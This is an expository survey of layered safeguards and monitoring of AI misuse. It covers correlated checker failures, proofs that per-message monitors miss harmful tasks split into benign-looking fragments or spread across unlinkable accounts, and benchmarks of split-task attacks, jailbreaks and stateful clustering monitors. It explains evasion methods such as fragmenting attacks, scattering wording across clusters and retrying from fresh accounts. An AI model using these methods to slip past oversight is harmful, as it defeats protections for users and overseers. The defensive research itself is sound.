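Suppose three checkers examine every payment, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Whether the independence assumption is realistic depends on why the checkers miss attacks.

Engineers met the same question when they considered writing several versions of a critical program and letting them vote. They hoped that teams which worked apart would produce programs that failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed why this doesn't follow. For each input x they defined θ(x), the proportion of all the programs people might write that would fail on x. An input on which many programs fail is a hard input. Two programs chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)².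 Averaging over the inputs that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be (E[θ])², where θ is the input's difficulty. The actual probability in the model is this plus the variance, Var(θ), which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and cannot be negative. So the programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard.

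For checkers, x is an attack and θ(x) is the chance that a checker misses it. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard, and each checker has a 2% chance of missing an easy attack and an 82% chance of missing a hard one. The average miss rate is then 10%. If two checkers failed independently, both would miss 1% of attacks, but the variance of θ(x) adds 5.8 percentage points, which brings the joint miss rate to 6.8%. Three checkers would all miss 5.5% of attacks, 55 times the rate for independent checkers, and ten would all miss 1.4%.

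The checkers in this example do not influence one another. But when one misses an attack, the attack is probably hard, so the next checker will probably miss it too. With these numbers, of the attacks that the first checker misses, 82% are hard and the second checker also misses 68%.

The checkers do worse against an attacker than the average suggests, because inputs arrive at random in Eckhardt and Lee's model, while an attacker can choose them. An attacker who knows which attacks are hard to catch and uses only those gets past all three checkers 55% of the time.

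Using different kinds of checker can reduce this dependence. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ_A and θ_B are the two patterns, the probability that a program of each kind fails on the same input is

E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

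The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and then the pair does better than two independent methods would.

Suppose half of all attacks are forged emails and half are altered invoices. Checker A misses 18% of the forged emails and 2% of the altered invoices, while checker B does the reverse. Each misses 10% on average. Together they miss 0.36% of attacks, compared with 1% if their misses were independent and 1.64% for two checkers of type A. The attacker gains nothing by choosing his method, because the pair misses 0.36% of either kind. Against two checkers of type A, he would send forged emails, and 3.24% of them would get past both.

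A firm needs to know each checker's miss rate for each kind of attack to use this result. Littlewood and Strigini complained that tests of intrusion detectors often reported only average rates. They also gave an upper bound that doesn't require independence, since a pair can never miss more attacks of a given kind than its better member does. In the example, A and B together can miss at most 2%, however strongly their misses are related within each kind. The bound fails if the attacker invents a kind of attack that nobody tested.

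*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Yet when the researchers formed every possible group of three and let the majority decide, the groups were on average about ten times more reliable than single versions. Some groups were less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The experiment also did not include attackers looking for shared flaws. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study of AI safeguards, found that combining separately measured miss rates underestimated how many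 attacks got past all the safeguards.

The calculations so far let any one checker stop an attack. If three checkers each flag 1% of harmless payments and their errors are independent, that rule blocks about 3% of harmless payments. A majority vote blocks only about 0.03%, but it lets an attack through when any two checkers miss it. In the example with easy and hard attacks, a vote of three checkers misses 9.3% of attacks, hardly fewer than a single checker, and a vote of five misses 9.6%. Adding checkers makes the vote more likely to miss hard attacks, because each checker is more likely to miss a hard attack than catch it.

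Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect, including a case in which seven versions do best and adding more makes the vote less reliable. They also considered a population of programs that each fail once in 5,000 runs on average. An engineer who assumed that the programs fail independently would expect a vote among five versions to fail less than once in a billion runs, but reaching that rate takes seventeen versions once the calculation allows for hard inputs.

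### When another layer makes things worse

These models suggest that adding another checker with the power to block always helps, even if less than people hope. Wolff (2016) disputes this in *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems*. She argues that new defences can interfere with existing ones and create vulnerabilities, and that enthusiasm for defence in depth has encouraged organisations to assume that more is better. For example, the firm might install a scanner that can open files in all ten sandboxes. An intruder who took over the scanner would then have a route between agents that were previously unconnected.

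The forum essay *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) adds that many layers are harder to think about as a whole, so a mistake in the overall safety argument is easier to overlook. Where the layers are people, they may also rely on each other. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) argues that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because of free riding, as when two staff members check the same operation and each leaves the work to the other.

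Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of intrusion detectors shows that if the system treats an attack as present whenever any detector flags it, an extra detector can only increase the share of attacks detected. The extra detector adds expense, computing time and false alarms, but it cannot make the others miss attacks they would have caught, as long as it leaves the rest of the system unchanged. A program that only reads a copy of the logs nearly meets that condition. The scanner with keys to every sandbox does not, nor does a filter that rewrites messages before other filters see them, or a second reviewer whose presence makes the first one careless.

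A single calculation can weigh the benefit of a second filter against the risk it adds. Suppose the first filter misses 10% of attacks and the second catches half of those, so the joint miss rate is 5%. If the second filter also opens a new route that works with probability r when the filters would otherwise have stopped the attacker, his overall chance of success is 0.05 + 0.95r. This is worse than the original 10% if r is above about 5%. If the second filter resembles the first and catches only a tenth of the attacks the first misses, the limit for r drops to about 1%. A filter that mostly repeats the work of an existing one therefore improves security only if any new route it opens is very unlikely to work.

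OscarD also objects that an intelligent adversary can look for a way through each layer, and that someone with the resources of a state may pass any number of weak layers with little extra effort. In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong compares such layers to six children standing in front of a tank. Three independent layers that each miss 20% of attacks together miss 0.8%, which is slightly better than one more expensive layer that misses 1%. But if one attacker in ten can defeat all three weak layers at will, and each layer still misses 20% on average, together they miss about 10%.

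Another commenter, zeshen, replies that safety engineers add barriers because even a very good one may fail, and that they do not take this as a reason to accept weak barriers. OscarD answers that budgets are limited, so spending on more layers leaves less for strong ones. The calculation supports him only if the firm can buy a layer that misses just 1% of attacks, even when the attackers are its most capable opponents. OscarD concedes that such strong assurances are hard to obtain, and that an argument for very low risk may contain a flaw nobody has foreseen.

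## Two proofs about what a monitor cannot see

Adding up weak signals works only if each record of an attack carries some signal. An attacker who knows this will try to leave none, and two papers from 2026 prove what happens if he succeeds. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang study a monitor that checks one message at a time, when the harm appears only once several messages are combined. Sun and colleagues study a service whose operator has every message but doesn't know which users share answers with each other.

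### Fragments that look harmless

In Hu and Wang's setting, several agents write to a shared workspace, and a final agent puts their output together and runs it. The attacker splits a harmful program into fragments, one for each agent. The attack is locally benign if every fragment is harmless as the monitor sees it but the assembled program is harmful. Let v(x) be what the monitor sees of a fragment x, let C be the assembled program, and let h be 1 for something harmful and 0 for something harmless. Then

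h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every fragment xᵢ, and h(C) = 1.

A monitor can still detect an attack made of locally benign fragments if the fragments are unusual, for example longer than ordinary messages. Hu and Wang therefore add a condition on the total variation distance between attack traffic and harmless traffic. This distance is the largest difference, over all sets of observations, between the probability that attack traffic falls in the set and the probability that harmless traffic does. It is 0 if the two kinds of traffic follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

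Suppose a monitor records only whether a message is short, medium or long. Of harmless messages, 50% are short, 40% medium and 10% long. Of attack fragments, 50% are short, 37% medium and 13% long. The largest difference is 3 percentage points, so the distance is 0.03.

Hu and Wang prove that for any monitor restricted to one such observation,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

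At a distance of 0.03, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 5% catches at most 8% of attack fragments, however large or well trained it is. A monitor flags each possible observation with some probability. Its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate is the sum, over all observations, of that probability multiplied by the difference between the observation's frequency in attacks and its frequency in harmless traffic. This sum is largest when the monitor always flags the observations that are more common in attacks and never flags the others, and it then equals the distance.

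In the example, a monitor that flags every long message catches 13% of the fragments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages. To reduce false positives to 5%, it can flag only half of the long messages, which catches 6.5% of the fragments. The 8% is therefore an upper limit that a monitor may be unable to reach.

The distance also limits AUROC, to about 0.53 in this example. An AUROC of 0.8 requires a distance of at least 0.3, so a high score proves that the two kinds of traffic differ. They may still differ when the score is near 0.5, because the monitor may be poor.

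Checking every fragment and stopping the run on any alarm helps less than it seems to. Suppose a run has three fragments, each at a distance of 0.03 and each checked at a false-positive rate of 5%. The detection rate for the whole run can't exceed 24%, and the false-positive rate for the run rises to about 14% if the errors are independent. If the firm tightens its thresholds to hold the run's false-positive rate to 5%, the detection rate can't exceed 14%.

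These limits don't apply to a monitor that examines the fragments together. Suppose each of three agents reports a digit. In harmless runs, the digits are random and unrelated. In attacks, any two are still random and unrelated, but the sum of all three always ends in 7. A monitor that sees only one or two digits can't distinguish attacks from harmless runs. A monitor that sees all three can flag every sum ending in 7, which catches every attack and wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs.

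The bound holds however much computing power the monitor has. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a different limit, which applies to prompt filters with less computing power than the model they protect.

### What the tests found

Hu and Wang ran one test on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection that comes with a trained detector. When they split attacks but left suspicious traces in the fragments, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. When the fragments were locally benign, its AUROC fell to about 0.5, and joining the fragments into one long text didn't raise it. A score for whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object had an AUROC of 1.0.

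Hu and Wang stress that splitting an attack is not enough to hide it from a monitor. In a second testbed, they kept the assembled attack the same and varied how much of it each fragment showed. One monitor followed data from untrusted sources to sensitive destinations. Its detection was perfect when that path was visible and no better than chance when the path was hidden. A statistical monitor that read one fragment at a time scored between 0.86 and 1.0 when the fragments looked suspicious, and about 0.60 when each looked harmless on its own. By Hu and Wang's formula, a score of 0.60 means a distance of at least 0.1, so even these fragments differed somewhat from harmless traffic.

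Hu and Wang then ran the attack on four openly available language models, 50 times on each. Without a defence, it succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and the local monitors did not change those rates. A gate that read the assembled program in decoded form, just before it ran, blocked all 50 runs for every combination of model and attack. With only 50 runs per combination, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 7%. They also told the gate what kind of disguise the attack used, which a real defender would seldom know. They present the gate as the best a defender could hope for, not as a product.

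### Why a wider view may not be enough

A monitor can have every fragment and still fail if it cannot read the form the harm takes. Hu and Wang compared several wider views on one of the four models, with every threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5%:

| What the monitor had | Attacks blocked out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All the fragments, as written | 0 |
| All the fragments and a set of standard decoders | 0 |
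| All the fragments and a language model's attempts to reconstruct the hidden content | 6 |
| All the fragments, read by AgentDojo's detector | 10 |
| The assembled program, decoded | 50 |

The language model did rate 76% of the attacks as suspicious, but also 34% of the harmless runs. Pramod and colleagues cite a similar result from other researchers' study of an agent that spread a hidden task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the hidden task, and only a stateful monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

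A monitor that doesn't know the disguise can still look for signs of a program in the combined text. Hu and Wang trained such a monitor only on harmless traffic, and it had an AUROC of 0.87. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, it detected only a quarter of the attacks. When the harmless traffic included real programming work, a similar check ranked the harmless code as more suspicious than the attack, so it would be useless to a firm with a coding agent. It also did worse than chance on a harmful instruction in ordinary language.

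The experiments cover only harmful programs, mostly split into three fragments within a single run, and Hu and Wang never measured the distance directly. The results therefore show only that particular monitors failed, and a better one might have succeeded with the same information. In one testbed, a statistical monitor scored about 0.48 on individual fragments, while a simple check for code scored 1.0 on the same fragments. In a side test with ten fragments instead of three, a local monitor detected 90% of the attacks, which suggests that dividing a task further can leave new evidence. The theorem is certain, but it doesn't establish how many real attacks come close enough to harmless traffic for it to matter.

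Good scores can also mislead. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records, a classifier that used only the length of each record had an AUROC of 0.94. Its AUROC fell to chance when Hu and Wang matched the attack records to the harmless ones in length.

Other proofs reach related conclusions without measuring distances. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a system can be unsafe even if each agent in it is safe alone. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) considers rules that two runs can break together even though each complies alone. It proves that a monitor that judges one run at a time can't enforce some of these rules without also rejecting runs that comply. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) adds that if a monitor's suspicion fades at a steady rate, an attacker can get a fresh chance by waiting a fixed time.

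*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) applies the same statistical limit to everything a public service records about its visitors, which is the widest view a defender has. If attacks and harmless use are equally likely, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + distance), so at a distance of zero no detector does better than a coin toss. Sun and colleagues show how an attacker can reduce the distance to zero even when the service keeps complete records.

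### Linked requests and pooled answers

A service can link two requests when they come from one account, or when payment details, network addresses or timing connect them. Sun and colleagues call such requests a "linkable group". They use "access coalition" for a party that receives a set of answers and can combine them. A linkable group need not match an access coalition, since one person may hold ten accounts that the service cannot connect, and ten colleagues who never compare their answers may use one account.

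The proof gives the defender every advantage except knowledge of the coalitions. The defender has unlimited computing power and the full history of requests, and it knows which linkable group each request belongs to. It may even know exactly what each answer would let its reader do. It must decide whether to allow or block each request before releasing the answer.

Three accounts that the service cannot connect might each request one part of a harmful task. In one scenario, a single person owns all three and combines the answers on his own computer. In the other, they belong to three strangers who never meet. The wording, order and timing of the requests, and the account details, are the same in both scenarios.

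Any rule for allowing and blocking requests makes the same decisions in both worlds, provided that any random numbers it uses are the same in both. The first request is the same in both worlds, so the rule makes the same decision. The records are then still identical when the second request arrives, so the decision is the same again, and so on to the end. If the rule allows all three requests, the attacker in the first world completes the task, while nobody does in the second. Blocking any or all of them stops the attacker in the first world and blocks at least one innocent user in the second, but it doesn't reveal which world is the actual one.

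Further analysis of the same records doesn't help. Suspicion scores, summaries, draft answers and measurements of the model's internal activity are the same in both worlds, because the service computes them from identical requests. A better model can classify a request's purpose more accurately, but it still has no data on where the answer goes. The monitors in Hu and Wang's tests worked once they could see the assembled result, but here the attacker assembles it outside the service.

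### How harmless users set the price of protection

Defence is still possible under the proof, since a service can always block more requests. Whether it is practical depends on how many harmless requests the service must block to stop one attack.

To stop a task, the service only has to block one of its necessary parts. But if it cannot tell the attacker's request for that part from the harmless ones, it must block them all to be certain. It will therefore choose the part that harmless users request least. If they make d requests for that part, and the service is willing to block B of them on average, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible attack success rate for a single attempt is

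1 − B/d,

or zero if B is at least d. With several tasks, the sum of their separate values of d takes the place of d. Suppose a task has three parts, for which harmless users make 10, 20 and 40 requests. Blocking every request for the first part stops the attack at the cost of 10 of the 70 harmless requests, or 14%. A service that will block only 5 on average can toss a coin once, block all requests for the first part if it comes up heads, and stop the attack half the time.

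The formula assumes that nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker from harmless users who request the same part. The defender does much better if harmless users recur in recognisable groups and the attacker uses new accounts. The service can then choose one necessary part of each task and block the first request for it from any unfamiliar group. Regular users lose one request and are then recognised. In Sun and colleagues' data, this rule stopped every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.80% of the harmless requests for the same functions.

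In the unfavourable case, harmless users also arrive through new accounts, and full protection requires blocking 17.54% of their requests. Sun and colleagues also generated hundreds of random groupings between these extremes. With wrongful blocks limited to 1%, the median attack success rate was about 80%, and nine tenths of the groupings had rates between 36% and 91%. A service whose customers hold long contracts is probably closer to the favourable case than a free chatbot that gains thousands of new users a day.

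### A test with 91 tasks

To test working monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic programming tasks in computer security and ran them only in a closed environment. A task qualified if commercial models refused it as a whole, the attacker's own smaller model couldn't do it alone, and the smaller model could finish it when a commercial service answered the parts separately. The main set had 91 tasks with 365 parts, plus 11,393 matched harmless requests. These requests asked for the same functions in ordinary contexts, and their answers passed the same tests. The researchers rotated which of the matched requests counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor couldn't succeed by recognising the attacker's wording.

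The tests compared ten policies: no defence, eight monitors that a service could run, and one policy with privileged access to an exact list of what each request provided. Wrongful blocks were capped at 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated background traffic. In the main test, single attempts at an attack succeeded 97.6% of the time against the best runnable monitor that stayed within both caps. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, the success rate was 99% or more for the policies within the caps. Once attackers could retry, no policy within the caps gave robust protection, because an attacker learns from a block that his request failed, but the defender can't tell whether the block stopped an attacker or an ordinary user.

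Five of the eight working monitors gave scores that separated the relevant functions from background traffic with an AUROC of about 0.97 or more, so recognizing those functions wasn't the main problem. But policies that blocked anything typically blocked the attacker's requests at almost the same rate as the matched harmless ones.

The privileged policy shows the effect of linkage most clearly. When it kept one shared record for all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the matched harmless requests. Keeping a separate record for each visible group eliminated these wrongful blocks, but the policy then stopped no attacks from new accounts. A reference policy given information about who pooled the answers stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests.

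The results for the working monitors are weaker evidence than the proof. Sun and colleagues adapted existing designs to a common format, and four of them used a small language model as judge. The adapted designs included *TwinGate* (2026), an earlier defence by the same lead author, and the clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues. Neither of these two blocked anything at the thresholds chosen for the main test, so the test provides little evidence of how well the original versions perform.

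The matched harmless requests were also flawed because they all began with the same 162-character passage, which the original attack requests lacked. Four monitors read only the first 400 characters of a request, so for nearly all the matched requests they never reached the question. With the passage in place, several monitors' scores separated the original attack requests from the matched ones almost perfectly. Removing the passage reduced that separation to about chance.

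The caps are open to dispute. In one replay, the matched requests made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. The privileged policy that stopped every attack blocked about a quarter of those matched requests, or 0.0155% of all harmless requests (about 1 in 6,500). One working monitor could also stop every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.09% of all harmless requests, if the researchers chose its threshold in hindsight. Sun and colleagues reject measuring blocks as a share of all harmless traffic, because including unrelated requests lowers the rate without helping the users whose work the service blocks. A provider might still accept these blocks for a few very dangerous tasks, where it would rather turn away many legitimate specialists than help one attacker.

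### Attackers who leave a difference

The two-worlds argument applies to requests that could equally well come from unrelated users, and real campaigns are often less careful. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) simulated distillation campaigns in real chat logs. In these campaigns, many accounts collect a model's answers to train a rival model. A monitor that compared groups of accounts, without any metadata linking them, caught simple coordinated campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. The group monitor also missed traffic that resembled ordinary users' requests.

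Khilar's explanation is that harmless users also coordinate. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company testing a model from ten accounts looks like a company copying it. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in one week out of ten and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 10% of weeks.

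Services can also link accounts using information other than the content of requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to help attribute the campaigns. One network mixed its traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

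A later case comes closer to the conditions of the proof. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Since real users wrote those requests, their content might look entirely ordinary. Anthropic says it connected them anyway. If so, the accounts left evidence other than the content of the requests.

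### What a defender can add, and at what cost

Hu and Wang's result implies that a defender should examine the assembled output just before it takes effect, in its final form. In the firm with ten agents, that means checking the payment against the supplier's earlier bank details and the record of who changed them, as well as reading the agents' messages. This check delays the payment. It also requires access to several agents' records, which adds to the sensitive data in the monitoring system. It is harder to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. *Pandora's Toolbox* notes that a monitor with every agent's context would overcome the division between agents, but that each party may have its own safety mechanisms.

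The linkage proof suggests that a public service first needs reliable identity, though this need not cover everyone. When Khilar gave a monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts. However, the test assumed that the monitor had access to the campaign's size and used a threshold set in hindsight.

Network addresses are a poor way to identify users. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) examines addresses that many subscribers share, and its method can only estimate how many people use each one. A service that treats such an address as one user will confuse strangers with one another. Stronger checks, such as identity documents, require users to give up privacy and exclude people who cannot or will not supply them. *Lacan* (2026) describes this conflict in anonymous networks, where ordinary users want to hide which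 sites they visit and site operators want to hold abusive visitors to account. Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as a possible compromise, since these could let users prove something about themselves, such as that they hold only one account, without giving their names.

A service can also require a fee, a deposit or a waiting period for each new account. An honest customer faces this only once, but an attacker who needs a fresh account for every request faces it each time. If the service takes a $50 deposit and keeps it after abuse, an attacker who splits a task across three accounts risks $150, plus $50 for every retry through a new account. The deposit will stop only attackers for whom the task is worth less than the total at risk, and it also turns away honest people with little money.

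The remaining option is to control how people use the outputs. A service might run generated code only in its own sandbox, restrict certain functions to authorised customers, or delay an action until it can verify the result. If the parts are combined inside the service, a monitor can inspect the whole. Customers who want to use the code elsewhere lose part of what they were paying for. Checking answers before release can also make them less useful to an attacker, though it doesn't reveal who will combine them. The service must then either hold back text until the check is complete or risk showing part of an answer that it later blocks.

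### Settings outside the assumptions

A firm that runs all its own agents usually has the linkage that a public service lacks, because it created the ten agents' accounts and knows they belong together. The agents' outputs also stay on the firm's systems until a payment or message leaves, so the firm has a chance to see the assembled result. Its harder problem is recognising the harm in the form it takes, which Hu and Wang describe.

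However, the firm does not know who is behind requests that come from outside. The mail agent receives messages from strangers, and the agent that answers customers may serve one attacker under five names. For these requests the firm has the same problem as a public service, so it needs to record which outside message led to each internal action. It can then see that a changed bank account and an urgent invoice both began with unknown senders, even if it cannot tell whether the senders are the same person.

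No single defender has all the records if the attacker divides his requests between companies. A provider that knows each of its customers perfectly can still miss a task if the attacker sent half of it to a competitor or to a model on his own computer.

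## Experiments on attacks spread over sessions and accounts

An attacker who divides a task between companies can also pick the model that suits each part. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model with safety training, and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that would comply. Together the models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets far more often than either did alone. Jones and colleagues concluded that testing models one at a time is inadequate, since a strong model can contribute to harm without writing anything malicious.

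Research on split attacks began with this paper and one by David Glukhov and colleagues from the same year. Later experiments test whether a monitor can catch such attacks by combining evidence from several requests. The task is much easier if the monitor already knows which requests belong together.

### When the service knows who is asking

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, noted that strong models don't refuse the example tasks in the 2024 paper, so those tasks couldn't show whether splitting gets past a refusal. For a harder test, they had a language model write several thousand multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and kept 50 that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Several strong models with looser safeguards also had to agree on each answer. Their agreement replaced an answer key, so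 a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong.

When the researchers asked directly, GPT-5 refused almost all of these questions and answered only 1% correctly. The most effective jailbreak, a prompt that tries to make a model ignore its safety training, raised this to 19%. On its own, a weak model did little better than guessing, but it got 51% right when it split each question into innocuous parts, asked GPT-5 about them and combined the answers. Splitting helped less against models that refuse less, and the best jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting with o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

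The researchers then tried to detect the attacks one request at a time. Llama Guard, a widely available safety filter, had an AUROC of 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The harmless requests in this test also came from biology questions that models answer freely, so the filter could not succeed just by recognising the subject.

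A stateful monitor can do better by judging users instead of individual requests. The simplest version rereads each user's most recent requests, but an attacker can push the harmful ones out of view by sending many harmless ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and had a language model judge them together.

A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose 10 of a user's 400 requests belong to an attack, and attack requests score one standard deviation higher than harmless ones on average, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. The 30 highest-scoring requests will include about three of those ten. Passing only these 30 to the second model raises the share of attack requests in its input from 2.5% to about 10%.

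In the experiment, this memory raised the AUROC of the specially trained filter only from 0.76 to 0.79. It raised the AUROC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, from 0.71 to 0.86, so the benefit depends on how well the model recognises patterns in its input. Attackers who sent enough harmless requests still drove up the false-positive rate of every monitor tested.

The memory also starts empty for each new account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the service can trace all of a user's requests to that user. They argue that changing accounts costs attackers money and may look unusual, but they did not test this.

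Requests are even easier to link when they all occur in a single conversation. In the October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a simulated user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests within one conversation. Part of the test set mixes in unrelated harmless requests. With a false-positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78% of the attacks. A monitor that also saw all the earlier messages in the conversation caught 94%.

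Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. In the one with the best timing, one model picked out relevant quotations and another scored only those. This pair caught 93% of the split attacks, and its first flag fell between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in 50% of them. The figure was 43% for the monitor that judged each action with the whole conversation in view, and 33% for the one that saw a single message. These timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the timing scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

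The benchmark also includes conversations in which the agent refuses the harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these, depending on the model. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing harmful. But a refused request may be useful evidence for shared monitoring, since the same person could try again from another account.

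### Finding related requests across accounts

Brown and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who use separate accounts, so keeping a memory for each user doesn't help detect them. They first built such an attack, in which a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, split a hacking exercise into narrow pieces and gave them to agents running on a stronger model, GPT-5.2. Each agent started a fresh conversation and saw only its own piece, which the weaker model described as ordinary engineering work.

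On ten hard exercises, the weaker model solved none alone and 37% with ten helpers. With twenty helpers it solved only 20%. The difference is only one or two exercises, but it fits the suspicion that an attacker who keeps dividing a task will eventually solve less. An ordinary monitor, which read one conversation at a time, caught this split attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

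The researchers' stateful monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A local monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the same text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This conversion is called embedding.
3. The system compares the vector e with the centre cⱼ of every existing cluster of earlier requests, and finds the cluster for which the inner product ⟨e, cⱼ⟩ is largest. If even this value is below a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, and the centre of that cluster moves slightly towards it.
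4. The cluster stores the request with its score, removes duplicates, and ranks its entries by suspicion.
5. If the request looks very suspicious, or the cluster has accumulated enough suspicion, the system sends the request and the most suspicious related entries to a second language model. This model reads across accounts and decides whether to allow or refuse the request. All other requests go ahead.

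The second model reviews a cluster of requests when the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a threshold and several of them also exceed a minimum. Suppose the service refuses a single request only at a score of 0.8, and reviews a cluster when its four highest scores add up to 1.5. Four requests that score 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 would each pass alone, but their total of 1.8 triggers a review. The second model is instructed to give more weight to suspicious steps in several sessions than to repetition within one.

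Clustering also keeps the number of comparisons manageable. A service with a million earlier conversations grouped into 5,000 clusters compares each new request with 5,000 clusters rather than a million conversations. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch would take roughly a trillion comparisons.

The monitor groups requests by similarity, without information about who owns the accounts. This works if the parts of an attack share traces of a common goal. In the firm with ten agents, the monitor might put a question about unpaid bills, a change to a supplier's contact record and a payment in three separate clusters because their subjects differ, though a shared supplier name might bring them together. It may also put requests from honest people doing the same work in the attacker's cluster, and the linkage proof limits how well any monitor can separate them from the attacker's.

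#### How much it caught

To simulate a busy service, Brown and colleagues inserted the attacks at random points in public records of coding agents and web assistants at work. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. In one example, they hid 272 attack conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. The ordinary monitor used for comparison ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

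| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Share of attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ordinary monitor did far better here than expected from its poor result in the earlier comparison, probably in part because a single refusal here counts as catching the whole attack.

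Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows but persists as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because its upper and lower halves use different false-positive rates. A plausible cause of the narrowing is that heavier traffic contains more harmless requests that resemble the attack, and these fill up the clusters.

The researchers also measured time to detection, the number of harmful turns the attacker completes before the monitor flags one. The score is zero if the monitor stops the first harmful turn, and a missed attack counts at its full length, so a monitor must be both reliable and quick to score well. On a near-worst-case version of this measure, with 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the score was 37.2 harmful turns for the ordinary monitor and 25.4 for the stateful one, about 30% fewer.

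At that setting, the stateful monitor caught 85% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The ordinary monitor needed a false-positive rate of 9% to catch as many. But 25 harmful steps may still be enough to steal one password, though perhaps not to work through a whole network.

About 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor, because they needed only a score and a comparison with the clusters. The rest had to wait for the second language model. Because most requests are hardly delayed, it is feasible to refuse an attack while it is under way, whereas reviewing logs overnight only reveals it afterwards.

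#### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, making more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They could start again whenever they liked, and they could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request joined, which is information few real attackers would have.

The researchers found two weaknesses. Small changes in wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, none of which collected enough evidence for a timely review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. They then had the monitor check a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest, and send the second model only the most suspicious entries, with duplicates removed.

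The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, though the researchers had not designed it to do so. People who try to break a model's safeguards reuse variants of the same prompt, even after changing accounts, so their failed attempts accumulate in one cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while more text within a single conversation helped only at first.

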